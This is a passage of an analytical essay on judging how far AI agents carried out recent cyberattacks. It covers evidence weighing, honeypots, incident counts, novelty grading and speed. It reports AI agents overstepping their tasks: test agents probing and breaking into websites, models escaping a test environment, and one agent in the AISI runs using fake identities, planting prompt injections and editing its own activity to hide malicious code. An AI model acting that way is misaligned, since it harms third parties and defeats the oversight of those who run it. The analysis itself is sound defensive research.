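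Clark gives four reasons to think the commands were written during the intrusion. They included a stray remark in Chinese, "See what else we can do", which would serve no purpose in a finished script. The commands were laid out in a way that suited a program that had to read the results and decide what to do next. Passwords and names found in one step appeared in the next. The intruder also copied a database table that, according to Clark, it had no reason to expect.

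The last of these is the least convincing. The intruder had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and may have read the name there. A script that looks for promising names could have done the same. Clark concedes that a script could also have passed values from step to step, and that any one of the formatting habits could occur in careful human work. Clark's argument relies on the habits all appearing together within two minutes. That is reasonable, but the habits are not independent, since a person who had asked a chatbot for a flexible attack script the day before might have ended up with several at once.

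The evidence is also much better for those 113 seconds than for the rest of the attack. Clark summarizes the whole attack as taking under an hour, but the timestamps in the same post run from 18:23 to 19:32. Nothing visible happened for 48 minutes of that time, between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. A person could have done that and chosen the next target in the meantime, so Clark credits the agent only with what followed the initial break-in.

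Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls a later attack the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from end to end. The intruder entered one server through a known flaw, then moved to a second, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and demanded payment. More than 600 separate pieces of code passed through the first server, many with comments explaining why each step was worth taking.

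Clark's best evidence of an AI agent is the intruder's response to an error. The intruder created an administrator account that didn't work. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that removed the faulty account, corrected the cause and made a new one. A script can retry much faster, and a person can diagnose a fault, but few people could find this one and write the repair in half a minute. An accurate response to an unexpected problem is much better evidence of an agent than speed alone. A person could also have pasted the error message into an AI assistant and sent back its answer, but hundreds of steps at that pace make this unlikely.

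The "end to end" claim is harder to support. The intruder logged in to the second server with an administrator's password, and a person may have supplied it, since Sysdig never saw where it came from. Sysdig also couldn't see the agent's instructions, so it couldn't tell whether the payment address in the ransom note was the criminal's own or one the model reproduced from its training data, where the same address appears as a standard example. The agent's commentary was not reliable either. The agent wrote in one comment that the victim's data was already backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

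Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) takes a calmer view of the same attack and argues that the human behind the agent is still accountable. This doesn't contradict Clark's technical findings, because somebody presumably set up the agent and stood to receive the money, even if nobody was watching when it broke in.

### Comparing three explanations

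Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses for cases where several explanations fit most of the facts. As he describes it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the analyst lists every plausible explanation, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and checks how well it fits each explanation. Heuer recommends trying to eliminate explanations instead of collecting support for a favourite, so the analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

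The method makes it obvious when evidence doesn't help to choose between hypotheses. Heuer's example is a fever, from which a doctor can infer that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. The likelihood ratio for a fever is near 1 for any two illnesses that both cause it.

The main candidates for who carried out an attack involving AI are a skilled person using AI, an unskilled person using AI, and an AI agent acting alone, meaning that nobody directed it to attack or chose its steps.

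| Evidence | Skilled person using AI | Unskilled person using AI | Agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with comments explaining each step | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Accurate repair of an unexpected error within seconds | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A person's instructions throughout the attack | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Instructions that correct the agent's technical errors | Fits | Fits poorly | Does not fit |
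| Requests for explanations of basic terms | Fits poorly | Fits | Does not fit |
| A full session record with no request to attack anything | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

The first two rows are the kind of evidence Clark relies on most. They count against a fourth explanation, that no AI took part, but they don't distinguish between the three explanations in the table. Only evidence from prompts and session records does that. Without it, an analyst can often say that an agent carried out an attack but not what sort of person, if any, was directing it.

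In the OALABS case, the hacker's repeated instructions rule out an agent acting alone. How he wrote to the agent over many sessions is the evidence for judging whether he was skilled, and there is less evidence against his being unskilled. Heuer's later steps include checking how far a conclusion depends on one or two items that could be mistaken or deliberately planted. The conclusion that a person was in charge would still hold without almost any single session, but the conclusions about his name and home town depend on far fewer sessions.

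In Clark's ransomware case, by contrast, there are no prompts, so all three explanations remain possible. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. This is slight evidence against close supervision by a skilled extortionist, who would probably have noticed the problem. A skilled extortionist who started the agent and left it alone might not have. Clark concludes that ransomware no longer requires a highly skilled criminal. That may be true, but this attack doesn't show it, because nobody knows how skilled the operator was.

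### When the AI belongs to the victim

Heuer's method works only if the list of possible explanations includes the right one. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

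The AI tool involved in the Binance hack was one of Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the hack was new only in involving the victim's AI, and the attackers need not have had any of their own.

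None of the three explanations in the table covers that. In the OALABS case, the agent did work that the hacker apparently could not do himself, so the logs are evidence of what AI adds to an attacker's abilities. At Binance, the AI tool was something for the thieves to take over, like an employee's account. Its records might contain a detailed account of a model's harmful actions but no information about the thieves' own use of AI. An investigator who finds traces of a model in an intrusion should therefore establish whose model it was before assessing its capabilities.

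The FBI's finding belongs to Rid and Buchanan's strategic layer. It identifies a culprit but doesn't establish how much of the theft, if any, AI carried out.

### Decoy servers

Some researchers study attackers without waiting for an incident, by putting a deliberately weak server, called a honeypot, on the internet. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one, so nearly every visitor is an attacker, a scanner or another researcher.

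Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, built a decoy to catch AI agents among ordinary attacks. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) reports 8,130,731 hacking attempts over about three months, and eight potential AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, which describes an earlier count, reports seven potential agents and one confirmed. The researchers saw no meaningful difference between the types of attack the agents used and those scripts already used.

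By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had counted 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. A potential agent has passed one test that ordinary software should fail, and a confirmed agent has also passed a second. One test is not enough at this volume, because even a test that wrongly flagged only one interaction in a million would produce about 17 false alarms, more than all the potential agents the project found. The three confirmed cases are therefore much stronger evidence of AI agents than the other 11.

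Palisade's figures count interactions, so they don't show what share of hackers use AI. The busiest single address accounts for more than 156,000 interactions, so a few scripts make up much of the total. The count would leave out an agent that recognised the decoy and left. The dashboard figures also stop before the incidents of 2026.

More recent work tries to identify which model is attacking. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that prompt an attacking agent to reveal characteristic habits. They ran attacks with 15 models and named the right one about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. In a separate experiment with four frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), they identified the right one in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing. Agents told to hide their identity still left useful evidence.

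These results are impressive, but the researchers ran the attacks themselves and had examples from each candidate model. A real attacker might use an uncatalogued or altered model. Thousands of people may also use the same model. The method could help investigators link two attacks or work out which provider to ask for logs, as Hugging Face had to do in July without it. It can't show what the person behind the agent asked for. Pasquini and colleagues mention an easier case, in which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified an attacker's model and framework from session logs and settings the attacker had accidentally exposed.

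### Counting published cases

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database at hackingincidents.ai, collects reported attacks since January 2023 in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attacker used AI. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks. Its editors give each attack two grades, one for the strength of the evidence that AI was used and one for how much of the attack the AI ran.

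| Grade | Meaning | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has direct evidence | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces such as the style of code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand | 33 |
| Ran on its own | The AI ran the attack | 25 |
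| Semi-autonomous | The AI ran part of it | 67 |
| Assisted a human | A person ran it with AI's help | 197 |

The first three grades largely follow the earlier ranking of evidence, with provider records and recovered prompts above inferences from code. But "confirmed" means only that AI took part in the attack. Even when the evidence for that is excellent, the evidence that the model ran unaided can be much weaker.

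A case can count as "confirmed" on the provider's own statement, if that comes with evidence, even when nobody else has checked it. Of the 289 cases, 201 have only one independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and 31 are known only from other incident databases. Many reports therefore depend on one company's account, and that company may sell either the AI or the defence against it.

The totals rise from 5 attacks in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The 92 attacks in which AI ran at least part of the operation all date from 2025 (13) or 2026 (79). Some of this rise probably reflects a real increase in the use of agents, but some could also come from more companies looking for AI and publishing what they find. The database can't separate the two, and its editors warn that it includes only what people noticed and wrote up.

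Nobody can calculate from these counts what share of attacks involve AI, because we also don't know how many attacks took place in total or how many investigators looked for AI and found none. Many of the early entries are frauds with cloned voices or faked video calls, which have little bearing on whether an agent can break into a network.

The gaps are unlikely to be random. An attacker who uses a commercial model leaves records with its provider, and a careless one leaves prompts on a server, so their attacks have a fair chance of being rated "confirmed". A careful attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves neither. At best, that attack would be rated "strong" because of the style of its code. At worst, it would look like the work of an ordinary script and be left out of the database.

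## Checking each step against what was already known

After establishing who or what took each step of an intrusion, an analyst needs to find out whether anyone had done the same thing before. Security teams keep several public catalogues that help with this, but none was designed to measure novelty, and each provides only part of the answer.

### What the public records can settle

Analysts usually start with ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit, has published since 2015. It sorts more than 200 techniques under about 15 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in, stealing credentials or moving through the network. MITRE adds techniques mainly after investigators have seen them in real intrusions. If a step matches an entry older than the attack, attackers had already used that general method. If nothing matches, the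 analyst learns much less, because the method may be old but rare.

The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which MITRE started in 1999, catalogues individual vulnerabilities and gives each publicly disclosed one a number. If the flaw used in an intrusion has an entry from before the attack, it was a known vulnerability and not a zero-day. The year in the number doesn't reliably show when the entry was published, because organisations reserve numbers in advance. The list mainly covers products that many people install. A flaw in one organisation's own website rarely gets a number, so the list is not much use when an AI agent attacks websites.

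The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Each entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. An entry from before the incident means other attackers were already using the flaw. An entry from afterwards may exist only because of the incident. CISA began the list in November 2021, so its entry dates don't show when older flaws, including the one used in the Equifax breach, were first exploited.

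The remaining dates come from the software maker's announcements of fixes and from public collections of exploits. In the Equifax case, exploit code was public within about a day of the fix, so the first intruders didn't have to discover anything. If they had got in a month earlier, somebody would have had to find the flaw first, but the break-in would have looked almost the same in Equifax's records.

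These dates show what an attacker could have looked up, but not what the attacker did. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and public records can only help identify the second kind. An agent that works out a published flaw for itself shows as much skill as the original discoverer. But the flaw may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have searched for it during the attack. Session records can reveal a search, but they can't rule out recall from training.

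### The problem of grain

The ATT&CK technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application" covers any use of a weakness in an internet-facing system, whether a bug or a mistake in the set-up. It applies to both the Equifax thieves, who exploited a flaw that had a published fix, and FIN11, which apparently exploited the Oracle flaw before a fix existed. Mapping every step of an intrusion to ATT&CK therefore shows that the general methods were familiar, but the attacker could still have found several zero-days.

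ATT&CK has separate entries for developing exploits and for obtaining them from others. Analysts need this distinction, but a victim's investigators seldom see this work because attackers do it on their own machines. The entries may be more useful when attackers use AI agents, because provider logs and recovered sessions can include the preparation as well as the attack.

Most zero-days belong to kinds of flaw that programmers have understood for years, such as SQL injection and buffer overflows, so it is a mistake to treat every zero-day as a new method. MITRE catalogues these kinds of flaw. Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, told Axios that AI models are largely exploiting classes of vulnerability that defenders have "known about for decades" and know how to prevent (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*).

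An analyst can make almost any attack look new or already known by changing how much detail the description includes. Hardly any intrusion since the 1980s is new if it is described as "exploited a flaw and copied some data", but nearly all are new if the description includes the exact server, code and order of steps. The analyst should choose the level of detail to suit the decision and state it before grading anything. A company that has to fix a product needs to know about the individual flaw, while one checking whether its existing defences still work needs to know about the class of flaw. An AI developer deciding how dangerous its model is needs to know whether the model found the flaw itself and how hard that was.

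### Four grades

A scale with four grades avoids both mistakes. It applies to one step at a time.

| Grade | What the analyst finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New class | Nobody had described a flaw or method that works this way | Spectre (2018), which lets attackers read secrets from traces a processor leaves when it guesses its next instructions |
| New instance of a known class | The kind of flaw is familiar, but nobody had published this one | The two-factor bypass that Google announced in May 2026 |
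| Adapted public exploit | The flaw was public, and the attacker modified existing code | The Slammer worm |
| Plain reuse | The attacker used a published method more or less as it was | Mirai's list of factory-set passwords |

The boundaries between grades are blurry. Even Spectre drew on older research into what an attacker can learn by timing a computer's memory. An attacker who reads the announcement of a fix and writes an exploit from scratch fits neither of the two middle grades well. The attacker didn't discover the flaw, but writing the exploit may have taken more skill than adapting someone else's. I would put this case with the adapted exploits and note the difference.

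The second grade covers a wide range of difficulty. Finding a hole in software that experts have searched for years is much better evidence of skill than finding one in a neglected, untested website, which may take minutes. An analyst should therefore also record how thoroughly other people had already looked.

### A zero-day that criminals prepared with AI

The two-factor bypass is the best-documented case of criminals holding a zero-day exploit that AI helped to develop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit as a script full of explanatory notes, with detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Official scores normally accompany published vulnerabilities, and nobody had published this one, so a human expert would have had little reason to include a score. Google has "high confidence"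 that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, but does not believe they used its own model, Gemini.

The evidence that a model wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the script, which would have come with the same notes and invented score. Google's case for AI discovery rests on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had coded an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check at login. Automated scanners look mostly for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss mistakes in logic, while a language model can read the code and notice the contradiction. AI discovery is therefore plausible, but human reviewers also find such mistakes by reading code, so the type of flaw is weak evidence that a model, rather than a person, found it.

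An attacker still needed a valid password to use the bypass. It is also unclear whether the criminals ever used it on a victim. They planned to exploit it on a mass scale, but Google says that its discovery of the flaw "may have prevented its use". The case is good evidence that criminals had such an exploit, but not that anyone lost data to it.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, said that for every zero-day it can trace to AI there are "probably many more", Greenberg reported. A witness who cited Google's findings in written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also expected that other AI-developed zero-days were already in use. Both statements are predictions. Google recognised this exploit partly by its style, and would have had less evidence of AI use if the criminals had written the script themselves after a model found the flaw.

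The same Google report describes attackers using AI on flaws that are already public. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check that public exploits for them worked. Each result would get one of the two lowest grades, but Google judges that the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases so that it would read code more like an experienced reviewer. If that works, it will mostly find new instances of known classes of vulnerability, because the examples all come from past cases.

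### Test agents on real websites

In early October 2026, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during pre-release testing, according to Sabin. Outside researchers have examined similar activity, some of which is documented in enough detail to assess.

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, worked with Corridor on a report about government websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), AI agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. They also made a basic attempt at SQL injection, a technique that a hacker magazine described in 1998 and that worked against TalkTalk in 2015. In the 40 seconds before the attempt, they entered various unusual codes for US states, and the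 researchers could not tell why.

Agents also tried to get into the Library and Archives Canada website. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) dates the attempts to 8 May and 9 June, while The News International's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hacks* (2026) gives 28 May for the first. One agent, tasked with finding divorce records from the early 1900s, began testing for vulnerabilities when it ran into obstacles. None of the attempts on the two governments' sites seems to have succeeded.

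Transluce found the tactics consistent with earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. The school data seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for AI research tasks. This suggests that someone was testing or training the agents, but does not identify who it was.

Cable, who co-wrote the Transluce report, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". The SQL injection attempt supports him, since it is plain reuse on the four-grade scale. But if it had worked, it would have exposed a flaw in that website that perhaps nobody had reported, and an analyst could have graded it as a new instance, even though the agent would have done exactly the same thing. The grade for a website flaw therefore depends partly on the victim, and how the intruder found the flaw is better evidence of skill.

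Some agents did get in. Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). Transluce's September findings also covered a US data site and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Access to non-public government data makes an incident more serious, but it doesn't raise the method's grade.

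Cable's verdict applies to the hacks he examined, and other agents went further. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that hosts free code libraries. The agents bypassed its e-mail verification and opened numerous accounts. They also discovered a zero-day that could have exposed other users' credentials, and tried to exploit it at least six times. The RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, but the researchers could not rule it out. The flaw involved temporary copies of web data that should have stayed private, a kind of problem security researchers have studied since at least 2017. It therefore looks like a new instance of a known class of flaw, and finding it looks much more advanced than the attempt on the Education Department.

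According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic has disclosed that three of its models got out of an isolated test environment and hacked two websites and the internal systems of a security company. Knowing that one victim was a security company doesn't tell us how difficult the attack was, any more than the names on Lapsus$'s list of victims do. The models could have got in with a zero-day or with a password that someone had left exposed, and those would get very different grades. Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests, while the agent at the Canadian archive had been asked to look for divorce records. So the Canadian attempt, though technically feeble, is better evidence that an agent may turn to hacking when nobody has mentioned it.

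### When only the combination is new

At RubyGems, the agents were trying to get data from the web, which they were not supposed to have access to. They uploaded more than 100 malicious files that made a connected documentation site fetch pages for them, then collected the results through another upload. Using a documentation site as a web browser is unfamiliar, although fake accounts, malicious uploads and the use of someone else's server as a go-between are all known methods.

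Analysts disagree about whether such combinations deserve credit. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, studied OpenAI agents that took data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and September 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that Asymmetric's researchers considered the methods sophisticated. The agents looked for exposed configuration files, created accounts, sent requests through third-party services and retrieved the results by unintended routes. But Michael Morgenstern, a partner at DayBlink Consulting, told Axios of the recent incidents that "None of these attacks are new" and argued that one person with AI can now run them at scale.

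Asymmetric and Cable disagree partly because they studied different sets of websites. They may also disagree because Cable judged individual hacks, while Asymmetric seems to have credited the agents for the whole attack route.

Defenders have a good reason to count combinations of steps. A security team that checks each event separately may see a new account, an upload and a request for a web page, each normal on its own. Only the sequence is suspicious, and a team that has never seen it before may miss it.

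The counterargument is that defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps. Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, made this case in 2011 using three e-mail attacks on their company in March 2009. The third used a zero-day, but they recognised the attack because other parts of it matched the first two. If defenders can recognise an attack that contains a zero-day by its familiar steps, they should also be able to recognise one that only puts familiar steps in a new order.

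Patent examiners face a similar problem, because most inventions combine existing parts. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a combination of familiar elements is probably obvious if it yields only predictable results. The same test works reasonably well for intrusions. Stealing a password and using it to reach another machine is a predictable combination, however many times the intruder repeats it. Turning a documentation site into a browser is less predictable, although making someone else's server fetch things is a well-known class of attack. The combination at RubyGems was inventive, but a defender who already restricted what the documentation server could reach would not have needed a new kind of defence.

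An analyst can record an unusual combination of steps as a separate finding, without changing the grades of the individual steps. Otherwise, readers may mistake old techniques for new ones, or overlook the combination because the techniques in it are old.

### Deception that nobody requested

The catalogues are least helpful when an agent attacks people instead of software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed such a case on 4 August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

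In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Alspach (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that OpenAI indicated in its own disclosure that its model's two actions did not involve social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people.

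The CVE list doesn't help here because the agent relied on a person's mistake rather than a flaw in the project's software. ATT&CK covers the methods, with entries for tampering with software before it reaches users and for creating fake accounts. There is also a close precedent in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux, where the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in 2024. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. The AISI agent also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow, a method Willison named prompt injection in 2022.

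AISI nevertheless calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". This is reasonable if "new" refers to the agent's choices rather than its methods. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had not seen an agent target real people with social engineering before. The evidence for this autonomy is unusually good because AISI set the task and could read what its agents did.

AISI qualifies the claim by noting that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering either. It adds that in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it still chose deception as a tactic, but it did not knowingly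 deceive a real person.

The 19 actions also should not be counted as independent cases, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Unauthorised actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, but the runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those later agents were reusing a method, even if the first agent had thought of it unaided.

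AISI lists this collaboration among the four most significant behaviours it found. But OpenAI's agents had started leaving notes for one another in the company's package repository in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported this on 6 August, two days after AISI's disclosure. An analyst who checked the public record on the day AISI published might well have graded the collaboration as new, and would have had to change the grade after the Axios report.

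## Judging speed and scale separately from skill

An intrusion can get the lowest grade for novelty at every step and still finish in hours instead of weeks, or reach a hundred companies instead of one. Several investigators of attacks from late 2025 and 2026 concluded that the methods were known and that AI had made them faster or more widespread. But by their own figures, some of these attacks were slower than that conclusion suggests, and others took some skill.

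### Known methods carried out fast

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack on one company that took less than ten hours. The attacker got in through a public API, which lets outside programs send requests to the company's systems. AI agents then searched the company's code for passwords and keys, used those to open the system where the company stored the rest, and eventually ran their own work on the company's AI services. Unit 42 counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, but thought the attack stood out for its efficiency and did not need a "novel zero-day or super elite tradecraft".

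Unit 42 estimates that several red teams, which companies hire to test their defenses by attacking them, would normally need about two weeks to do as much. Ten eight-hour days make 80 hours, so the agents were at least eight times as fast, or about 34 times if the teams worked around the clock for all 14 days. The estimate is based on experience, because nobody tested red teams on the same network. Some of the evidence that the attacker used AI comes from the attacker's claims during ransom negotiations, when an extortionist has good reason to seem formidable. But Unit 42 also found signs of AI use itself, including calls to several models at once and notes that passed information between agents.

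*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026) describes how a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker didn't need a software flaw and got in by trying commonly reused passwords on management pages that the owners had left open to the internet without a second login check. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write the tools. AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium and said the advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

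Six hundred devices in 39 days is about 15 a day, far slower than Mirai, which also relied on weak passwords. More unusually, in several organisations the attacker went on from the firewall into the internal network and copied the complete database of staff passwords.

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports the largest number of separate victims. A Chinese-speaking hacker's agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The agents ran on Cairn, a free problem-solving platform. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), a report for the security company NorForge, explains that the operator gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. Agents post each fact they discover on a shared board, and other agents use it to decide what to try next. The hacker's instructions were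 fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and an automated system supplied the targets.

Sysdig has published four cases. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes the earliest, in which an attacker found credentials in public cloud storage and used a documented route to gain administrator powers within minutes. The 10 May database theft and the later ransomware attack both began with known flaws. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 29 May in which an agent broke out of its container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and copied passwords and keys for a whole cluster of machines. Clark considered the techniques well known in every case, and wrote that the shift in the 10 May attack was "one of cost, not capability".

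| Case | Reached | Time | Way in | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware (Unit 42) | 1 company | Under 10 hours | Public API | One blocked attempt |
| Websites (Claims Journal) | Over 100 companies | About 3 weeks | Weaknesses in websites | About 1,100 sites, by subtraction |
| Firewalls (AWS) | Over 600 devices | 39 days | Weak passwords | "Repeated", but no count |
| Cloud account (Brucato and Clark) | 1 organisation | 8 minutes to administrator, about 2 hours in all | Exposed credentials | Listed individually |
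| Database theft, 10 May (Clark) | 1 organisation | Just over an hour | Known vulnerability | None |
| Container escape, 29 May (Clark) | 1 cluster | Not given | Known vulnerability | One route unavailable |
| Ransomware (Clark) | 2 servers | Not given | Known vulnerability, then a password of unknown origin | Several, mostly repaired |

### What one break-in cost

Only the website case has a cost estimate. The agents started on 25 September and had tried more than 1,200 sites about 21 days later. Fagerland estimated that they had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

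| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per victim | $5,000 ÷ 100 | $50 |
| Cost per site tried | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | About $4 |
| Victims per day | 100 ÷ 21 | About 5 |
| Sites tried per day | 1,200 ÷ 21 | About 57 |
| Success rate | 100 ÷ 1,200 | About 8%, or one in 12 |

The $50 includes failed attempts, but not the hacker's time, the servers or the setup work. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts the cost at around $5 per attack project. That is close to the $4 above, but both figures come from NorForge, so they aren't independent evidence.

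The 8% success rate may be a little low, because some attacks were probably still running when Reuters counted them. It also applies only to the kind of site the hacker chose, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk to a bank. One typical task that Fagerland translated specified high-traffic shopping sites in four countries, all checked by a program to confirm that customers could place orders.

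The campaign is evidence of scale but hardly of speed. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so the hundred successes add up to some 2,300 hours of work, or 96 days. The hacker fit them into three weeks by running many attacks at once. Nobody has reported how long the failed attempts took, but if they took as long as the successful ones, about 55 attacks were under way at any moment.

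The extent of the harm is less clear. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents had taken. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the site in question held only product support pages. By contrast, a September spree documented by the Israeli firm Gambit Security involved only 25 companies, but the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

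It is also uncertain whether one person was responsible. Reuters writes of a single hacker, while Fagerland describes a cluster of activity on 14 control panels and calls those behind it a group. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three attackers using Cairn overall. The number of victims per attacker, which makes the case alarming, is accurate only if the panels were grouped correctly.

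The figures also don't show how an ordinary scanner would have performed. It might have got into some of the same sites for less than $50, but nobody has published a comparison.

### Observations that show only pace

The intruder went from stolen credentials to administrator privileges in eight minutes, which is about the usual speed by Sysdig's own baseline. The company concluded in 2023 that the average cloud attack took ten minutes or less from start to finish, and Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, writes that this still holds for attacks involving AI.

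Large counts are no better as evidence of skill. The total of more than 50 techniques in ten hours depends on how finely ATT&CK divides an attacker's behaviour. The attacker in that case also had an agent write an 80-page report on the victim's weaknesses, which shows mainly that a model can write quickly. The agents also set up several overlapping ways back into the network. That would rate well for persistence on Buchanan's scales, but each was standard, and a person with more time could have set them all up.

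Parallel sessions are common in ordinary automation. In the 10 May intrusion, 12 requests for stored passwords came from 11 internet addresses within 22 seconds. Clark says that spreading requests this way defeats defences that look for many requests from one address, and that sophisticated scripts do it too.

Short gaps between steps can be evidence of autonomy, because a person who approves each step needs time to read and decide. Morin makes this argument, saying that an AI attacker "doesn't pause" and that the 10 May intruder showed no hesitation. But that description fits only the last two minutes of the attack, which came after the 48-minute gap in Clark's timeline. Even an unbroken run of quick steps would not show that any of them was difficult.

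### Observations that may show skill

An agent's response to a failure is more informative. The ransomware agent Clark describes repaired the faulty administrator account in half a minute, and it stopped trying to forge a login token once the server's reply showed that the forgery could not work. Later, the database blocked the deletion of some records because other records depended on them, and the agent's next command dealt with that dependency. Clark points out that a simple retry would not have worked.

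A competent database administrator could have made these repairs, so they are evidence of ordinary professional skill. But the same agent also failed to save its encryption key, which was a beginner's mistake. The operator's next ransomware, described in Sysdig's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), did not repeat it. ZeroFox, another security company, attributes the correction to the operator learning during the roughly three weeks between attacks. If so, the later version doesn't show that the original agent would have noticed its mistake.

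On 29 May the agent adapted to a machine it had not seen before. It sent harmless test messages to check that its method of delivering code worked, listed the possible ways out of the container, found one unavailable and used another. Clark calls the techniques textbook but says the agent chose each step based on the previous result. That takes more judgement than running a fixed list of steps, but it is well short of discovering a new escape technique.

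The agent also obeyed an instruction that someone had planted in an error message, which Clark says a human reader would have skipped over. Its obedience helps to identify it as an AI but suggests poor judgement. The planted instruction also suggests that researchers had set up the machine as a decoy. Breaking into a decoy may show real adaptability, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a well-defended company.

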